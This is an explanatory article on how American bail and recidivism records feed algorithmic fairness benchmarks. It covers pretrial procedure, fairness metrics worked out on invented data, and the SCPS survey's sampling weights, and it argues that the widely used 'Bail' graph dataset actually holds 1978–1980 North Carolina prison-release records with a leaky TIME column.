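# Recidivism and Bail Data in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarks

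## Bail, pretrial release and the measures of fairness

Algorithmic fairness is a branch of machine learning that studies whether a model's predictions or mistakes differ between groups of people, and how to change the model when they do. Researchers need data to test their methods, and many have used records from American police, courts and prisons, which show whom the police arrested, who went free before trial, who missed a court date and who had a new arrest later. These records are useful because they usually give a person's race, they include later outcomes, and the predictions affect decisions about people's liberty. But each column comes from a particular step in a legal process, and a word like "released" or "rearrested" can mean different things at different steps.

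### From arrest to the end of a case

Officers can often write a citation for a minor offense and let the person go, but they take someone arrested for a felony such as burglary to jail for booking. Booking creates the first record, which includes personal details, fingerprints and a photograph, according to *Criminal Justice System Process*, a chapter of an open textbook. The next steps vary by county. *Pretrial Release Process*, a guide to the system in Santa Cruz County, California, says that bail is first set from a preset schedule. Pretrial services staff then carry out an assessment and send the judge a report on people still in custody. A county that uses a risk score would naturally include it in this report.

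The prosecutor decides whether to file charges. If the prosecutor files none, the jail must release the arrested person, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *The Justice System*. Police data can therefore include arrests that never led to a court case.

If charges follow, the defendant sees a judge, in most places one to two days after the arrest (Dobbie and Yang, 2021, *The US Pretrial System*). The judge first decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the defendant committed an offense. According to King County's *Life of a felony case*, which describes the procedure around Seattle, judges generally base this decision on a written certification of the allegations, and must release the defendant unconditionally if they don't find probable cause. A judge who does find it then considers pretrial release, meaning freedom until the court decides the case. In many parts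 of the country the whole hearing takes between ten seconds and a few minutes.

A judge can release a defendant on his own recognizance, which requires only a promise to return, or add conditions such as drug testing or electronic monitoring. The judge can also set money bail, a sum that the defendant or someone else must post and that he generally forfeits if he misses trial or commits a new offense. Finally, the judge can order him held without bail. The order records the type of release and any bail amount, but it does not show whether the defendant was released. In a 2009 federal sample of felony defendants from the 75 largest counties, which Dobbie and Yang summarize, 38 percent were released on money bail and another 34 percent stayed in jail because they did not pay the bail set for them.

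When a defendant pays bail and is released, the court's docket records each hearing and whether he attended. If police arrest him again, they create a new booking record, and the arrest may lead to a case in another county. Whoever builds a dataset has to match these new records to the original case. A defendant who stays in jail can't miss court or commit a crime in the community, so his file contains no useful outcome to learn from. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

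The case itself produces more records as it proceeds. A grand jury's indictment or a prosecutor's written "information" states the formal charge. The defendant enters a plea at arraignment, and the case ends in a dismissal, a guilty plea or a verdict, which the court records as the disposition. After a conviction, a probation agency often conducts a presentence investigation for the judge, who then imposes a sentence. Terms of more than a year are generally served in state prison, which records the dates of admission and release. A parole board may release him under supervision before his full term ends.

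### What a court may try to predict

For most of American history, the main purpose of bail was to bring defendants back to court. Starting in the 1970s, jurisdictions began to let judges detain people they thought dangerous. The federal Bail Reform Act of 1984 made danger to "any other person or the community" part of the bail decision. *Pretrial Release and Pretrial Detention*, a chapter of a legal textbook, notes that the Supreme Court has since accepted crime prevention as a constitutional consideration in setting bail. According to Dobbie and Yang, by 2021 the federal courts and at least 40 states explicitly considered public safety, while New York and a few other jurisdictions still considered only the risk of flight.

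A pretrial court may consider two events that have little in common: failure to appear and a new crime before the case ends. Among released felony defendants in the 2009 sample, 17 percent missed a court date and 16 percent were arrested again within a year. Only 3 percent were still missing a year after release, so most people who fail to appear have not fled. Dobbie and Yang cite evidence that text-message reminders sharply reduce missed dates, which suggests that many defendants did not know when to come. A dataset that merges the two events into a single "violation" column gives a forgotten hearing and an alleged robbery the same label.

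Recidivism, by contrast, is a return to crime, which researchers usually track after a sentence or a release from prison. Its definition may vary from one study to the next, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023). Some studies count new arrests, others new convictions or returns to prison, and these measures identify different groups of people. Someone on parole, for example, can go back to prison for breaking a condition of supervision without committing a new crime.

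Predictions at bail, sentencing and parole also concern different people. A bail judge sees nearly everyone whom a prosecutor charges, all of them legally innocent, and needs a forecast that runs only until the case closes. By sentencing, most people who were innocent or whose guilt could not be proved have dropped out. The forecast then covers years, and the law treats it as one factor alongside punishment for the offense. A parole board sees only people who have served part of a prison term, and decides whether to release them early. A formula that ranks prisoners well by their chance of reconviction may therefore rank newly arrested people badly by their chance of missing a hearing.

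The distinction between pretrial rearrest and longer-term recidivism is not always kept in practice. In *Beyond the Algorithm*, Picard, Watkins and colleagues built a research tool to study pretrial decisions in New York City, but had it predict any new arrest within two years because a longer window gives steadier estimates. Of the defendants who were rearrested, 36 percent had their new arrest before the original case closed. The other 64 percent were counted as rearrested because of arrests made after it closed, when the bail decision no longer applied.

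### Risk assessment instruments and benchmarks

A risk assessment instrument is a formula that scores a person's chance of a later event. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026) lists prior arrests, charges and convictions, age and supervision history as typical inputs. The output is a score or category that officially only advises the judge. Pretrial versions are often shorter than general ones and cover rearrest and failure to appear, according to *What are Risk and Needs Assessments?* (CSG Justice Center, 2017).

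The US Department of Justice's 2024 report on artificial intelligence and criminal justice describes how risk assessment instruments are built. The simplest add up points. Others use a regression, which weights each factor by how strongly it was associated with the predicted outcome in past cases, and some recent ones use machine learning. Some take more than 100 inputs and others fewer than ten. Race was an input in some early instruments but is not in modern ones. Instruments usually use preset thresholds to convert the score into "low", "moderate" or "high", but each has its own thresholds, so "high risk" has no common meaning across them. One product can also include several formulas. COMPAS, a commercial product, has separate scales for pretrial release, general recidivism and violent recidivism.

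The New York tool, for example, has nine inputs: prior convictions, prior jail or prison sentences, prior failures to appear, probation status, the type and severity of the charge, other open cases, age and gender. It sorts people into five categories. About one in ten people in the "minimal" category were arrested again within two years, compared with more than seven in ten in the "high" category.

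A benchmark is a dataset and a task that many researchers share so that they can compare methods by score. In fairness research, the dataset has input columns, a column for the sensitive attribute (usually race) and a target column with the outcome. A researcher trains a model on part of the file, tests it on the rest, and reports its accuracy and a gap between the groups, which can be any of several quantities. A smaller gap at about the same accuracy counts as progress. For example, *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik, 2021) introduced three new datasets, including one about whether a court should release a defendant on bail, and used them to test whether its technique made five existing neural networks fairer.

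### The measures, worked out on 200 invented people

In a hypothetical example, an instrument labels each person high or low risk, and a later record shows whether they had a new arrest ("the event"). Groups A and B have 100 people each.

| | High risk, event (TP) | High risk, no event (FP) | Low risk, event (FN) | Low risk, no event (TN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Group B | 24 | 12 | 16 | 48 |

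The letters stand for true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. "Positive" here means a high-risk label, so a true positive is a correct prediction of a bad outcome. The usual measures are as follows, where N is the size of the group.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of the group with the event | (TP + FN) / N | 50/100 = 50% | 40/100 = 40% |
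| False positive rate: of people without the event, the share labelled high risk | FP / (FP + TN) | 20/50 = 40% | 12/60 = 20% |
| False negative rate: of people with the event, the share labelled low risk | FN / (FN + TP) | 10/50 = 20% | 16/40 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value: of people labelled high risk, the share with the event | TP / (TP + FP) | 40/60 = 67% | 24/36 = 67% |
| Event rate among people labelled low risk | FN / (FN + TN) | 10/40 = 25% | 16/64 = 25% |
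| Share of the group labelled high risk | (TP + FP) / N | 60/100 = 60% | 36/100 = 36% |
| True positive rate: of people with the event, the share labelled high risk | TP / (TP + FN) | 40/50 = 80% | 24/40 = 60% |

Calibration means that people with the same score have the event equally often, whatever their group. Writing Y = 1 for the event, S for the score and G for the group, the condition is

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) for every score s.

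This instrument has only two scores, high and low, and it passes because both groups have the same rate at each score, 67 percent for high and 25 percent for low.

Two further measures compress the comparison into a single number, which is why papers on new methods like them.

- Statistical parity difference is the share labelled high risk in one group minus the share in the other: (TP + FP) / N for A, less the same for B. Here it is 60% − 36% = 24 percentage points.
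- Equal opportunity difference is the gap between the true positive rates: TP / (TP + FN) for A, less the same for B. Here it is 80% − 60% = 20 points.

Many papers report only the size of the gap, without its sign. The equal opportunity difference also depends on which outcome the researcher codes as positive. If that outcome is "no new arrest" instead of "new arrest", the measure compares how often people with no new arrest get a low-risk label, which is 60 percent in group A and 80 percent in group B. The gap happens to be 20 points again, in the other direction, but it now concerns people with no new arrest who were wrongly labeled high-risk, rather than people with a new arrest who were wrongly labeled low-risk.

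Among these 200 people, members of group A who have no new arrest are twice as likely as their counterparts in group B to be labeled high risk. Yet a high-risk label indicates the same probability of a new arrest in both groups, so whether the instrument counts as fair depends on which measure is used.

Closing one gap between groups can make the predictions worse. If a researcher picks 24 people at random from group B's low-risk pile and relabels them high risk, both groups have 60 high-risk labels and the statistical parity difference is zero. But on average only six of those 24 have the event, so group B's positive predictive value drops from 67 to 50 percent and its false positive rate rises from 20 to 50 percent, above group A's 40. The equal opportunity difference shrinks to 5 points, so a paper that reported only this and the statistical parity difference would show an improvement.

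Every measure here except the statistical parity difference also uses the recorded event as the true outcome. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, a form of label bias, these measures can still be calculated, but the results are wrong.

Real data can resemble the invented table. Picard and colleagues applied their tool to more than 175,000 people arrested in New York City in 2015. The two-year rearrest rate was 43 percent for Black defendants, 34 percent for Hispanic defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. The three rates were nearly equal in the "high" category, at 72, 71 and 70 percent, but differed more in the "moderate" category, at 39, 33 and 26 percent, so calibration held only roughly. The team then merged the top two categories to mimic a court that detains everyone above a cut-off. Among people with no new arrest, this rule would have detained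 23 percent of Black defendants, 17 percent of Hispanic defendants and 10 percent of white defendants. These errors are hypothetical because no court used the tool, but an ordinary formula without race among its inputs produced them.

The argument over which of these measures should count became public in 2016, when the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the scores predicted about equally well for both groups. ProPublica had compared false positives, while Northpointe had compared how likely defendants with the same score were to reoffend. ProPublica also published its data, which became a standard test for fairness methods. The data gave researchers real defendants, their race, their scores from a tool in actual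 use and a recorded outcome, along with a well-known complaint that they could claim to fix with a new method. Picard and colleagues observe that the debate over race and risk assessment draws largely on a single study of one tool in one county.

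## The federal survey of felony defendants in large counties

The 2009 figures that Dobbie and Yang summarize come from State Court Processing Statistics (SCPS), a federal program that followed samples of felony defendants through the courts of large American counties. For about two decades, it was the closest thing the United States had to national data on bail. Researchers have used it to study racial disparity in judges' decisions and to test algorithms for choosing whom to release. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study based on it when they present their bail dataset. Local contractors collected the SCPS data by copying details of each case from court, jail, prosecutor and police files, without interviewing defendants.

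### How the series began

In the early 1980s no national system followed criminal cases from their arrival in a local court to the sentence. In 1983 the Pretrial Services Resource Center, with funding from the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the statistical agency of the US Department of Justice, set out to learn whether such a system could work. The project's archive entry, the bureau's *National Pretrial Reporting Program Series*, describes a first trial in three jurisdictions and a second phase that worked out procedures. In the summer of 1987 the organizers planned a third phase with 40 jurisdictions and limited it to felony defendants, partly because many of the bureau's other projects covered only felonies.

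The first full wave followed in 1988. The bureau repeated the survey every two years until 2006, renamed it State Court Processing Statistics starting with the 1996 wave, and last ran it in 2009.

Most researchers know the data as ICPSR 2038, its number at the Inter-university Consortium for Political and Social Research, a data archive at the University of Michigan. The collection holds the waves from 1990 on in one cumulative file and, for some years, in separate files. The waves through 2004 contain 118,556 cases, according to *Pretrial Release of Latino Defendants in the United States, 1990-2004* (Levin, 2009). The archive made variable names consistent across waves, but not every variable existed in every year, so a column can be empty for a whole wave. The 2006 file has 25 variables that the cumulative file lacks.

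The archive restricted access to all of this in August 2011. Applicants must explain why they need the data, sign a data use agreement and a privacy certificate, and document an ethics review, according to the archive's record, the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *State Court Processing Statistics, 1990-2009* (2014). The restriction probably helps explain why SCPS never became a standard benchmark for fairness methods, while the COMPAS data, which anyone can download, did. Levin's version, which adds county statistics to the 1990–2004 waves, has a separate archive record that lists no such restriction.

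### Drawing the sample

Statisticians at the Census Bureau designed a two-stage sample, and the design stayed the same from 1988 on. They started with the 75 most populous counties, which held about 37 percent of the US population and about half of reported serious violent crime, according to a filing for the last wave, the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *State Court Processing Statistics, 2009*.

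They then sorted the 75 counties into four groups, or strata, by population, reported crime and number of felony filings. They took all ten counties in the stratum with the heaviest caseloads and drew 30 more at random from the other three. In the second stage, each chosen county supplied every felony case filed on certain business days in May. The busiest counties supplied five days of filings, and those with the lightest caseloads supplied 20, which counted as the full month. The bureau sampled only one month because following each defendant took so much time and money.

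Each record therefore stands for several defendants. Its weight is

total weight = (counties in the stratum ÷ counties sampled from it) × (20 ÷ filing days supplied).

The archived data contain the weights as COUNTYWT, CASEWT and their product, TOTALWT. The official report on the 2009 wave, Reaves (2013), *Felony Defendants in Large Urban Counties, 2009*, gives the final weights for that wave.

| Stratum | Counties sampled | County weight | Filing days | Day weight | Total weight |
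|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (heaviest caseloads) | 9 of 10 | 1.111 | 5 | 4 | 4.44 |
| Two | 7 of 12 | 1.714 | 10 | 2 | 3.43 |
| Three | 9 of 18 | 2.0 | 10 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Four (lightest caseloads) | 14 of 35 | 2.5 | 20 | 1 | 2.5 |

The file has 16,694 defendants from 39 counties, including Broward County, Florida, where the COMPAS data come from. They are weighted to represent about 56,000 defendants. Los Angeles, for example, supplied 1,112 records at a weight of 4.44, which together represent 4,942 defendants.

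The plan called for 40 counties, but Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas, did not provide its data, so the weights of the nine other counties in its stratum were raised from 1 to 1.111 to compensate. Cook County, which includes Chicago, sent records from its circuit court but left out felony cases that ended in its municipal courts. The bureau added 248 municipal cases from 2006 to fill the gap and cut the county's weight to 2.16. About one in five of the Cook County records in the "2009" data is therefore from 2006. Reaves's text also lists Nassau County, New York, among the counties, while his table of weights has Fairfax County, Virginia, in its place.

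Contractors followed each case until it ended or May 31, 2010, whichever came first. They followed murder cases for up to two years. About 15 percent of cases were still open after a year.

### What goes wrong without the weights

Suppose two hypothetical counties supply 400 records each. County A, in stratum one, releases 40 percent of its defendants before trial, while County B, in stratum four, releases 80 percent.

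| | Records | Released | Weight | Defendants represented | Released, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| County A | 400 | 160 | 4.44 | 1,776 | 710 |
| County B | 400 | 320 | 2.5 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Both | 800 | 480 | | 2,776 | 1,510 |

Counting rows without weights gives a release rate of 480/800, or 60 percent, but the correct weighted rate is 1,510/2,776, or 54 percent. The unweighted rate is too high because the lenient county has half the rows but only 36 percent of the defendants. The real file is similarly skewed, with the 14 counties in stratum four making up 32 percent of the 2009 records but only 24 percent of the defendants. A machine-learning model trained on unweighted rows will fit those counties more closely than their share of defendants warrants.

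Even with the weights, pooled data can show a racial gap in release rates that doesn't exist within any county. Suppose three-quarters of the defendants in County A are Black and the rest white, and County B has the reverse. Each county releases its Black and white defendants at the same rate, but that rate is higher in County B. In the pooled rows, 50 percent of Black defendants and 70 percent of white defendants are released. With the weights, the figures are 46 and 65 percent. Most of the gap remains because it comes from where people were arrested, and only a comparison within each county removes it.

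The sampling also makes the estimates less certain than the number of rows suggests. Black defendants made up 44.7 percent of the 2009 total. If the 16,694 records were independent draws, the standard error of that figure would be about 0.4 percentage points. Reaves gives 2.3 points, about six times as much, because the racial makeup of the sample depends heavily on which counties were in it. In an ordinary significance test on the rows, many chance differences would appear real.

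### What each record contains

Each record covers one defendant in one case, so a robbery with three defendants produces three records. The coding manual for the last wave, the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *State Court Processing Statistics (SCPS) 2009*, sorts the items into eight groups: the case, pretrial release, court appearances, new arrests, other changes in release status, the verdict or other outcome, the sentence, and the prior record.

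| Column | What it records |
|---|---|
| Charge | The two most serious charges at the first court appearance, ranked by maximum sentence; the first must be a felony |
| Prior record | Earlier arrests, convictions and missed court dates, and whether the defendant was on probation or parole |
| Race and ethnicity | Two separate items, one for race and one for Hispanic or Latino origin |
| Release type | The condition that actually got the defendant out, which may differ from the one the judge first set |
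| Bail amount | The full sum set, not the portion (often 10 percent) that the defendant paid |
| Failure to appear | A missed court date for which the court issued an arrest warrant |
| Rearrest | A new arrest while the sampled case was still open |
| Sentence | Prison, jail, probation or another penalty, and its length |

Some of these definitions can mislead a researcher who knows only the column names. "Released" covers anyone who left custody at any time before the case ended, including people who first spent weeks in jail and people who later went back to jail for breaking a condition. A transfer to a mental hospital or an immigration facility doesn't count as release. Release on recognizance includes people whom police cited and let go before they saw a judge, so not every release in the file was a judge's decision.

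Some counties list Hispanic as a race, alongside Black and white. For defendants listed as Hispanic, coders had to enter race as unknown and record the Hispanic origin separately. Dropping rows with unknown race therefore removes Hispanic defendants, and removes more of them in some counties than in others.

### Who and what is missing

SCPS excludes people whose most serious charge was a misdemeanor, along with cases that involved only a probation violation, a parole violation or a fugitive warrant. It also covers only the 75 most populous counties, leaving out the more than 60 percent of Americans who live elsewhere.

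The counties also differ in which arrests reach the sample. In some, prosecutors reviewed every felony arrest and dropped the weak cases before filing. In others, prosecutors did not screen arrests this way, and the weak cases appear in the data as dismissals. A higher dismissal rate in one county may just mean that its prosecutors dropped weak cases after filing.

The rearrest data are also incomplete. Reaves notes that information on arrests outside the county that released the defendant was not always available. The survey also excludes arrests made after the one-year study period or after the original case closed. The median released defendant's case took 163 days, so the typical window is much shorter than a year, and it varies from person to person. Someone whose case lasted ten months had far more time to be rearrested within the window than someone who pleaded guilty after six weeks.

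### The rates in the last wave

In the 2009 wave, 62 percent of felony defendants were released before their case ended. Judges denied bail to only 4 percent, and the rest of those who stayed in jail had not posted the bail set for them. The median bail was $6,000 for those who got out and $25,000 for those who did not. Half of the releases came within a day of arrest, but about one in ten took more than a month. These results are now 17 years old and predate many bail reforms.

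Allowing for sampling error, the 17 percent failure-to-appear rate that Dobbie and Yang cite could be roughly 15 to 19 percent, and the 16 percent rearrest rate could be 14 to 18 percent. Both rates varied a good deal by charge.

| Most serious charge | Released | Failed to appear | Rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| All felonies | 62% | 17% | 16% |
| Robbery | 44% | 10% | 24% |
| Assault | 63% | 10% | 14% |
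| Burglary | 49% | 18% | 22% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 49% | 28% | 19% |
| Fraud | 80% | 17% | 12% |
| Drug trafficking | 63% | 18% | 18% |
| Driving-related | 73% | 18% | 11% |

Defendants charged with robbery had the highest rearrest rate but were among the least likely to miss court. About half of the rearrests were for a felony, so the rearrest column groups a new robbery with a petty theft unless the researcher separates them.

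Some cells are too small to support strong conclusions. Reaves reports that no released murder defendant had a new arrest, but the weighted count of these defendants was only 46, which means perhaps 10 to 20 actual records.

Release also depended strongly on a defendant's criminal history. Three-quarters of people with no prior conviction were released, compared with 41 percent of those with ten or more and 31 percent of people on parole. The misconduct rates cover only released defendants, who therefore had lighter records, on average, than felony defendants as a whole.

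The biggest change over the series was in how defendants were released. The share of releases that required money rose from 37 percent in 1990 to 61 percent in 2009, and commercial bail bonds accounted for nearly all of the increase. The failure-to-appear rate fell from 24 percent before 1996 to 17 percent, while the rearrest rate ranged from 13 to 21 percent. These trends alone do not show that money bail caused more defendants to return to court.

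### The bureau's warning

The Bureau of Justice Statistics had already advised against that kind of conclusion. In March 2010 it published *Data Advisory*, a two-page notice on the limits of the data. The notice lists bail bondsmen, prosecutors, academics and journalists among the regular users of SCPS.

Its main point is that SCPS data can show patterns but not their causes. The bureau's example is the claim that one form of pretrial release works better than another. Suppose defendants out on a commercial bond miss fewer hearings than those released on a promise. The bond may be the reason, or people who can raise a bondsman's fee may also have steadier jobs and families who would have got them to court anyway. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need data on community ties, employment, income, education, drug use and mental health, none of which SCPS collected because of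 cost and limited access to records.

The bureau calls any statement based on SCPS about how well a particular local program prevents misconduct "misleading." The data do not show whether a release condition was closely or loosely supervised, or whether the agency was well run or short of staff and money. The bureau also says in the advisory that SCPS cannot be used to evaluate matters that officials weigh in setting release policy, such as jail crowding and the usefulness of pretrial risk assessments.

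A researcher can still train a model to estimate which released defendants had a new arrest, and report its accuracy, without making a causal claim. But the claim that courts would see fewer missed hearings or less crime if they followed the model is causal. It is about what would happen under a different policy, so it needs assumptions from outside the data.

### Since 2009

Kim, Santos and colleagues (2019) report in *National Pretrial Reporting Program, Final Report* that the bureau stopped SCPS after the 2009 wave over concerns about cost and about how well the sample represented the country. They had tested a cheaper approach for the bureau, asking local agencies for totals instead of collecting individual cases. The test ran into serious trouble because several agencies often shared the work in one county, many of their computer systems could not produce summaries, and agencies defined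 "pretrial defendant" differently. Some included traffic cases, while others counted only people in jail awaiting trial.

In 2021 the bureau revived the project under its original name, the National Pretrial Reporting Program. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *NPRP Draft Part A* (2022) describes a far larger survey, which would collect every felony case filed in 2019 in 125 of the 200 largest counties. It would cover more than a million defendants and follow each case for at least two years. Staff would link records from courts, jails and pretrial agencies to criminal histories, and would also request defendants' risk assessment scores. The follow-up period overlaps with the pandemic, which disrupted courts and jails. The survey would also include only cases from courts of general jurisdiction, so it may omit felony cases that end in a lower court, like the ones missing from Cook County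 in 2009. Researchers would again have to apply for access.

The fieldwork was due to end in late 2024. In January 2026 the project's web page, the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *State Court Processing Statistics (SCPS) and National Pretrial Reporting Program (NPRP)*, still described data collection as under way and gave 2009 as the latest year with data. The bureau does not appear to have published any results from the new program. Another of its projects, Criminal Cases in State Courts, is more recent, but the bureau's *Case Processing* lists its contents as charges, defense counsel, demographics, case outcomes and sentences, not who was released before trial or what they did afterwards.

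## The Bail graph dataset and where its records come from

Researchers have to apply for the SCPS records, but anyone can download a dataset that supposedly covers the same kind of defendants over the same years. Agarwal and colleagues released it in 2021 as the Recidivism graph, to test NIFTY, their method for making certain neural networks fairer and more stable. Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, call it Bail and count it among the most common test sets in their field. Its records appear to describe prisoners whom North Carolina released in the late 1970s and 1980, and probably have nothing to do with bail.

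A graph here is a set of people (nodes) with links (edges) between some pairs of them. A graph neural network predicts something about each person from that person's data and the data of the people linked to them. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the Bail graph has 18,876 defendants whom US state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009. Each defendant has 18 features (input columns), and 321,308 edges link pairs of defendants. Race is the sensitive attribute. The task is to classify each defendant as "bail" (unlikely to commit a violent crime if released) or "no bail" (likely to commit one).

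### The source that the paper cites

Agarwal and colleagues cite Jordan and Freiburger (2015), a journal article on race and sentencing, as their source. Jordan and Freiburger did use SCPS, but only the 2000, 2002, 2004 and 2006 waves, which don't cover the full period from 1990 to 2009. They matched Black, Hispanic and white defendants on other recorded characteristics, then compared who received a community sanction, jail or prison, and for how long. They did not study whether people released on bail committed new crimes.

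The full SCPS series does cover those years, so Agarwal and colleagues might have used it and cited the article only as an example. But the known counts don't match. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes a version with 151,461 defendants, 47,141 of whom are released adults recorded as Black or white. Another filter could reduce that to the Bail graph's 18,876, but Agarwal and colleagues don't mention one.

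### The match with North Carolina's prison records

A much older collection covers 18,876 people, exactly the number of nodes in the Bail graph. *Predicting Recidivism in North Carolina, 1978 and 1980* (Schmidt and Witte, 1988) describes two tapes from the state's Department of Correction. One was meant to hold everyone released from a North Carolina prison between July 1977 and June 1978, and the other everyone released between July 1979 and June 1980. The tapes had 9,457 and 9,679 records. Schmidt and Witte deleted 130 from each, almost always because the release date fell outside the period, which left 9,327 and 9,549 people.

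The number of columns also fits. The codebook lists 19 variables for each person, which leaves 18 features if one of them serves as the label.

An earlier paper also connects the North Carolina records to the "1990–2009" description, which makes it less likely that the two matching numbers are a coincidence. In *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse*, Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested a method on what they called bail outcomes from two state courts in 1990–2009. Lakkaraju also co-wrote the NIFTY paper. Ross and colleagues cite Schmidt and Witte as their source and link to the North Carolina codebook. All 16 input column names they list are in that codebook, including unusual ones like JUNKY and WORKREL. They define one column, RULE, as the number of prison rule violations during the person's sentence, which makes no sense for someone awaiting trial. So the wrong description had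 already been applied to the North Carolina data before NIFTY came out. The "two different" courts may be a garbled reference to the two groups of released prisoners.

*Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) describes a bail dataset that also has 18,876 defendants, but gives its source as "an anonymous county" and cites a 2016 paper on decision rules. For a user study, Rawal and Lakkaraju built a deliberately biased bail model whose rules depend on whether a defendant has a job and pays rent. The North Carolina codebook has neither column. Perhaps the group had two bail datasets and the descriptions got mixed up, but the papers don't explain the discrepancy.

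| Paper | People | Source cited | Meaning given to the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawal and Lakkaraju | 18,876 | A 2016 paper on decision rules | High or low risk of committing crimes on bail |
| Ross and colleagues | About 8,000 after processing | Schmidt and Witte | High or low risk of recidivism |
| Agarwal and colleagues, main text | 18,876 | Jordan and Freiburger | Likely or unlikely to commit a violent crime |
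| Agarwal and colleagues, appendix | 18,876 | Jordan and Freiburger | More or less likely to commit a violent or nonviolent crime |
| Qian and colleagues | 18,876 | Agarwal and colleagues | Bail or no bail |

The Bail graph very likely contains the North Carolina release data. This conclusion comes from comparing documents, not from any statement by Agarwal and colleagues. Their project page, *Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik, 2021), still had the original description at the start of December 2026, with no correction.

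Checking the column names in the released data would be a more direct test. Agarwal and colleagues put the data in their public code repository, but the README gives neither the source nor a list of columns. If the column names include JUNKY, TSERVD and RECID, there would be little doubt about the source.

### What the records contain

If the match is right, the codebook gives the actual meaning of every column.

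| Column | Definition in the codebook |
|---|---|
| WHITE | 0 if the person is Black, 1 for everyone else |
| MALE, MARRIED | Sex, and marital status at release |
| AGE | Age at release, in months |
| SCHOOL | Years of schooling; 0 means the information is missing |
| ALCHY, JUNKY | Whether the person's record indicates a serious alcohol problem, or use of hard drugs |
| PRIORS | Number of earlier incarcerations; −9 means the information is missing |
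| FELON, PROPTY, PERSON | Whether the conviction was for a felony, a crime against property, or a crime against a person |
| TSERVD | Months served |
| RULE, WORKREL | Number of prison rule violations, and whether the person took part in work release |
| SUPER | Whether the release was supervised, for example on parole |
| FOLLOW | Months from release until the state's records were searched in April 1984 |
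| RECID | 1 if the person returned to a North Carolina prison in that time |
| TIME | Months from release until that return |
| FILE | Which of three samples the record belongs to |

This list includes no bail decision, bail amount or court date. Everyone in the data had already been convicted and served time in prison. A model trained on these records therefore can't show whom a judge should release before trial.

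The label would be RECID, a return to a North Carolina prison. That leaves out new arrests that didn't lead to prison and prison terms in other states. The codebook doesn't record whether someone came back for a new crime or for breaking parole rules. PERSON and PROPTY describe the original crime, not a later one. The data can't support the claim that the label identifies people likely to commit a *violent* crime.

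The label also covers a different length of time for each group. Schmidt and Witte followed the first group for 70 to 81 months and the second for 46 to 57. Someone who went back to prison five years after release would count as a recidivist in the first group but not in the second. A model can separate the groups using FOLLOW because the two ranges don't overlap. But a researcher who thinks all these people were on bail has no reason to look for a difference in follow-up time.

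Agarwal and colleagues list the race column's values as Black and white, but WHITE is 1 for everyone who isn't Black, including Native American, Hispanic and Asian prisoners. Schmidt and Witte say there were few prisoners in these other groups, so the effect on group averages is probably small. The coding does slightly change the meaning of NIFTY's main fairness test, which flips each person's race and counts how many predictions change, because the test compares "Black" with "not Black". On this test, a standard graph network changed its prediction for 9 percent of people without NIFTY and 0.8 percent with it.

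Missing data are a larger problem. Schmidt and Witte set aside 4,709 records from the first group and 3,810 from the second because they lacked at least one variable. Any analysis of all 18,876 people includes these 8,519 records, which are 45 percent of the total. ALCHY and JUNKY are always zero in them. According to the codebook, these zeros are meaningless, but a model trained on them without correction will treat them as "no alcohol problem" and "no hard drugs". Missing criminal histories are coded as -9 in PRIORS, which a model will treat as the number of earlier prison terms unless someone recodes it.

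Other researchers have used the same collection under its real name and avoided some of these problems. *Social Determinants of Recidivism* (Shirvaikar and Lakshminarayan, 2020) kept 10,357 people, which matches the number of complete records. But it imprecisely describes the outcome in its four datasets as recidivism within a fixed period, generally two or three years, whereas the North Carolina follow-up lasted between almost four and almost seven years.

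### A column that may give away the answer

Schmidt and Witte used survival models, which estimate the time until an event, to predict *when* people would return to prison. TIME was therefore part of the outcome they were studying. Using it as an input to predict *whether* people return is a serious mistake, because its value depends on what happened after release. Machine-learning researchers call this label leakage, meaning that an input contains information about the answer that wouldn't be available when the prediction is made.

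For people who returned, TIME is the number of months until they did. For people who never returned, it is usually zero and occasionally the length of the follow-up period, according to the codebook. An example with four invented people, each followed for 75 months, shows how much can be inferred from TIME.

| What happened | RECID | TIME | FOLLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned after 14 months | 1 | 14 | 75 |
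| Returned within the first two weeks | 1 | 0 | 75 |
| Never returned (usual coding) | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Never returned (occasional coding) | 0 | 75 | 75 |

A simple rule that uses no information about a person's age, crime or history gets three of the four right. It predicts a return if TIME is more than zero but less than FOLLOW. In the real data, it would fail only for the few people who returned almost immediately or right at the end of the follow-up period.

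Agarwal and colleagues don't list their 18 features, so it isn't certain that TIME is one of them. But the codebook has 19 variables, and removing only the label leaves 18. Removing TIME as well would leave 17, unless they added another feature.

The published results are consistent with this. Two teams that left out TIME could barely predict who would return, while a team that used the 18-feature version did far better.

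| Study | People | Features | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | About 8,000 | 16, without TIME | Neural network | 64.3% |
| Shirvaikar and Lakshminarayan | 10,357 | 13, without TIME | Logistic regression | 64.6% |
| Shirvaikar and Lakshminarayan | 10,357 | 13, without TIME | Random forest | 65.2% |
| Shirvaikar and Lakshminarayan | 10,357 | 13, without TIME | Support vector machine | 65.8% |
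| Qian and colleagues | 18,876 | 18 | Neural network that ignores the graph | 88.1% |

An accuracy of 64 percent is poor for this data. The precision and recall that Ross and colleagues report imply that about 63 percent of their test cases had the more common label, so a model that gave everyone that label would have done almost as well. (They tuned their model for a different measure, which may have cost it some accuracy.)

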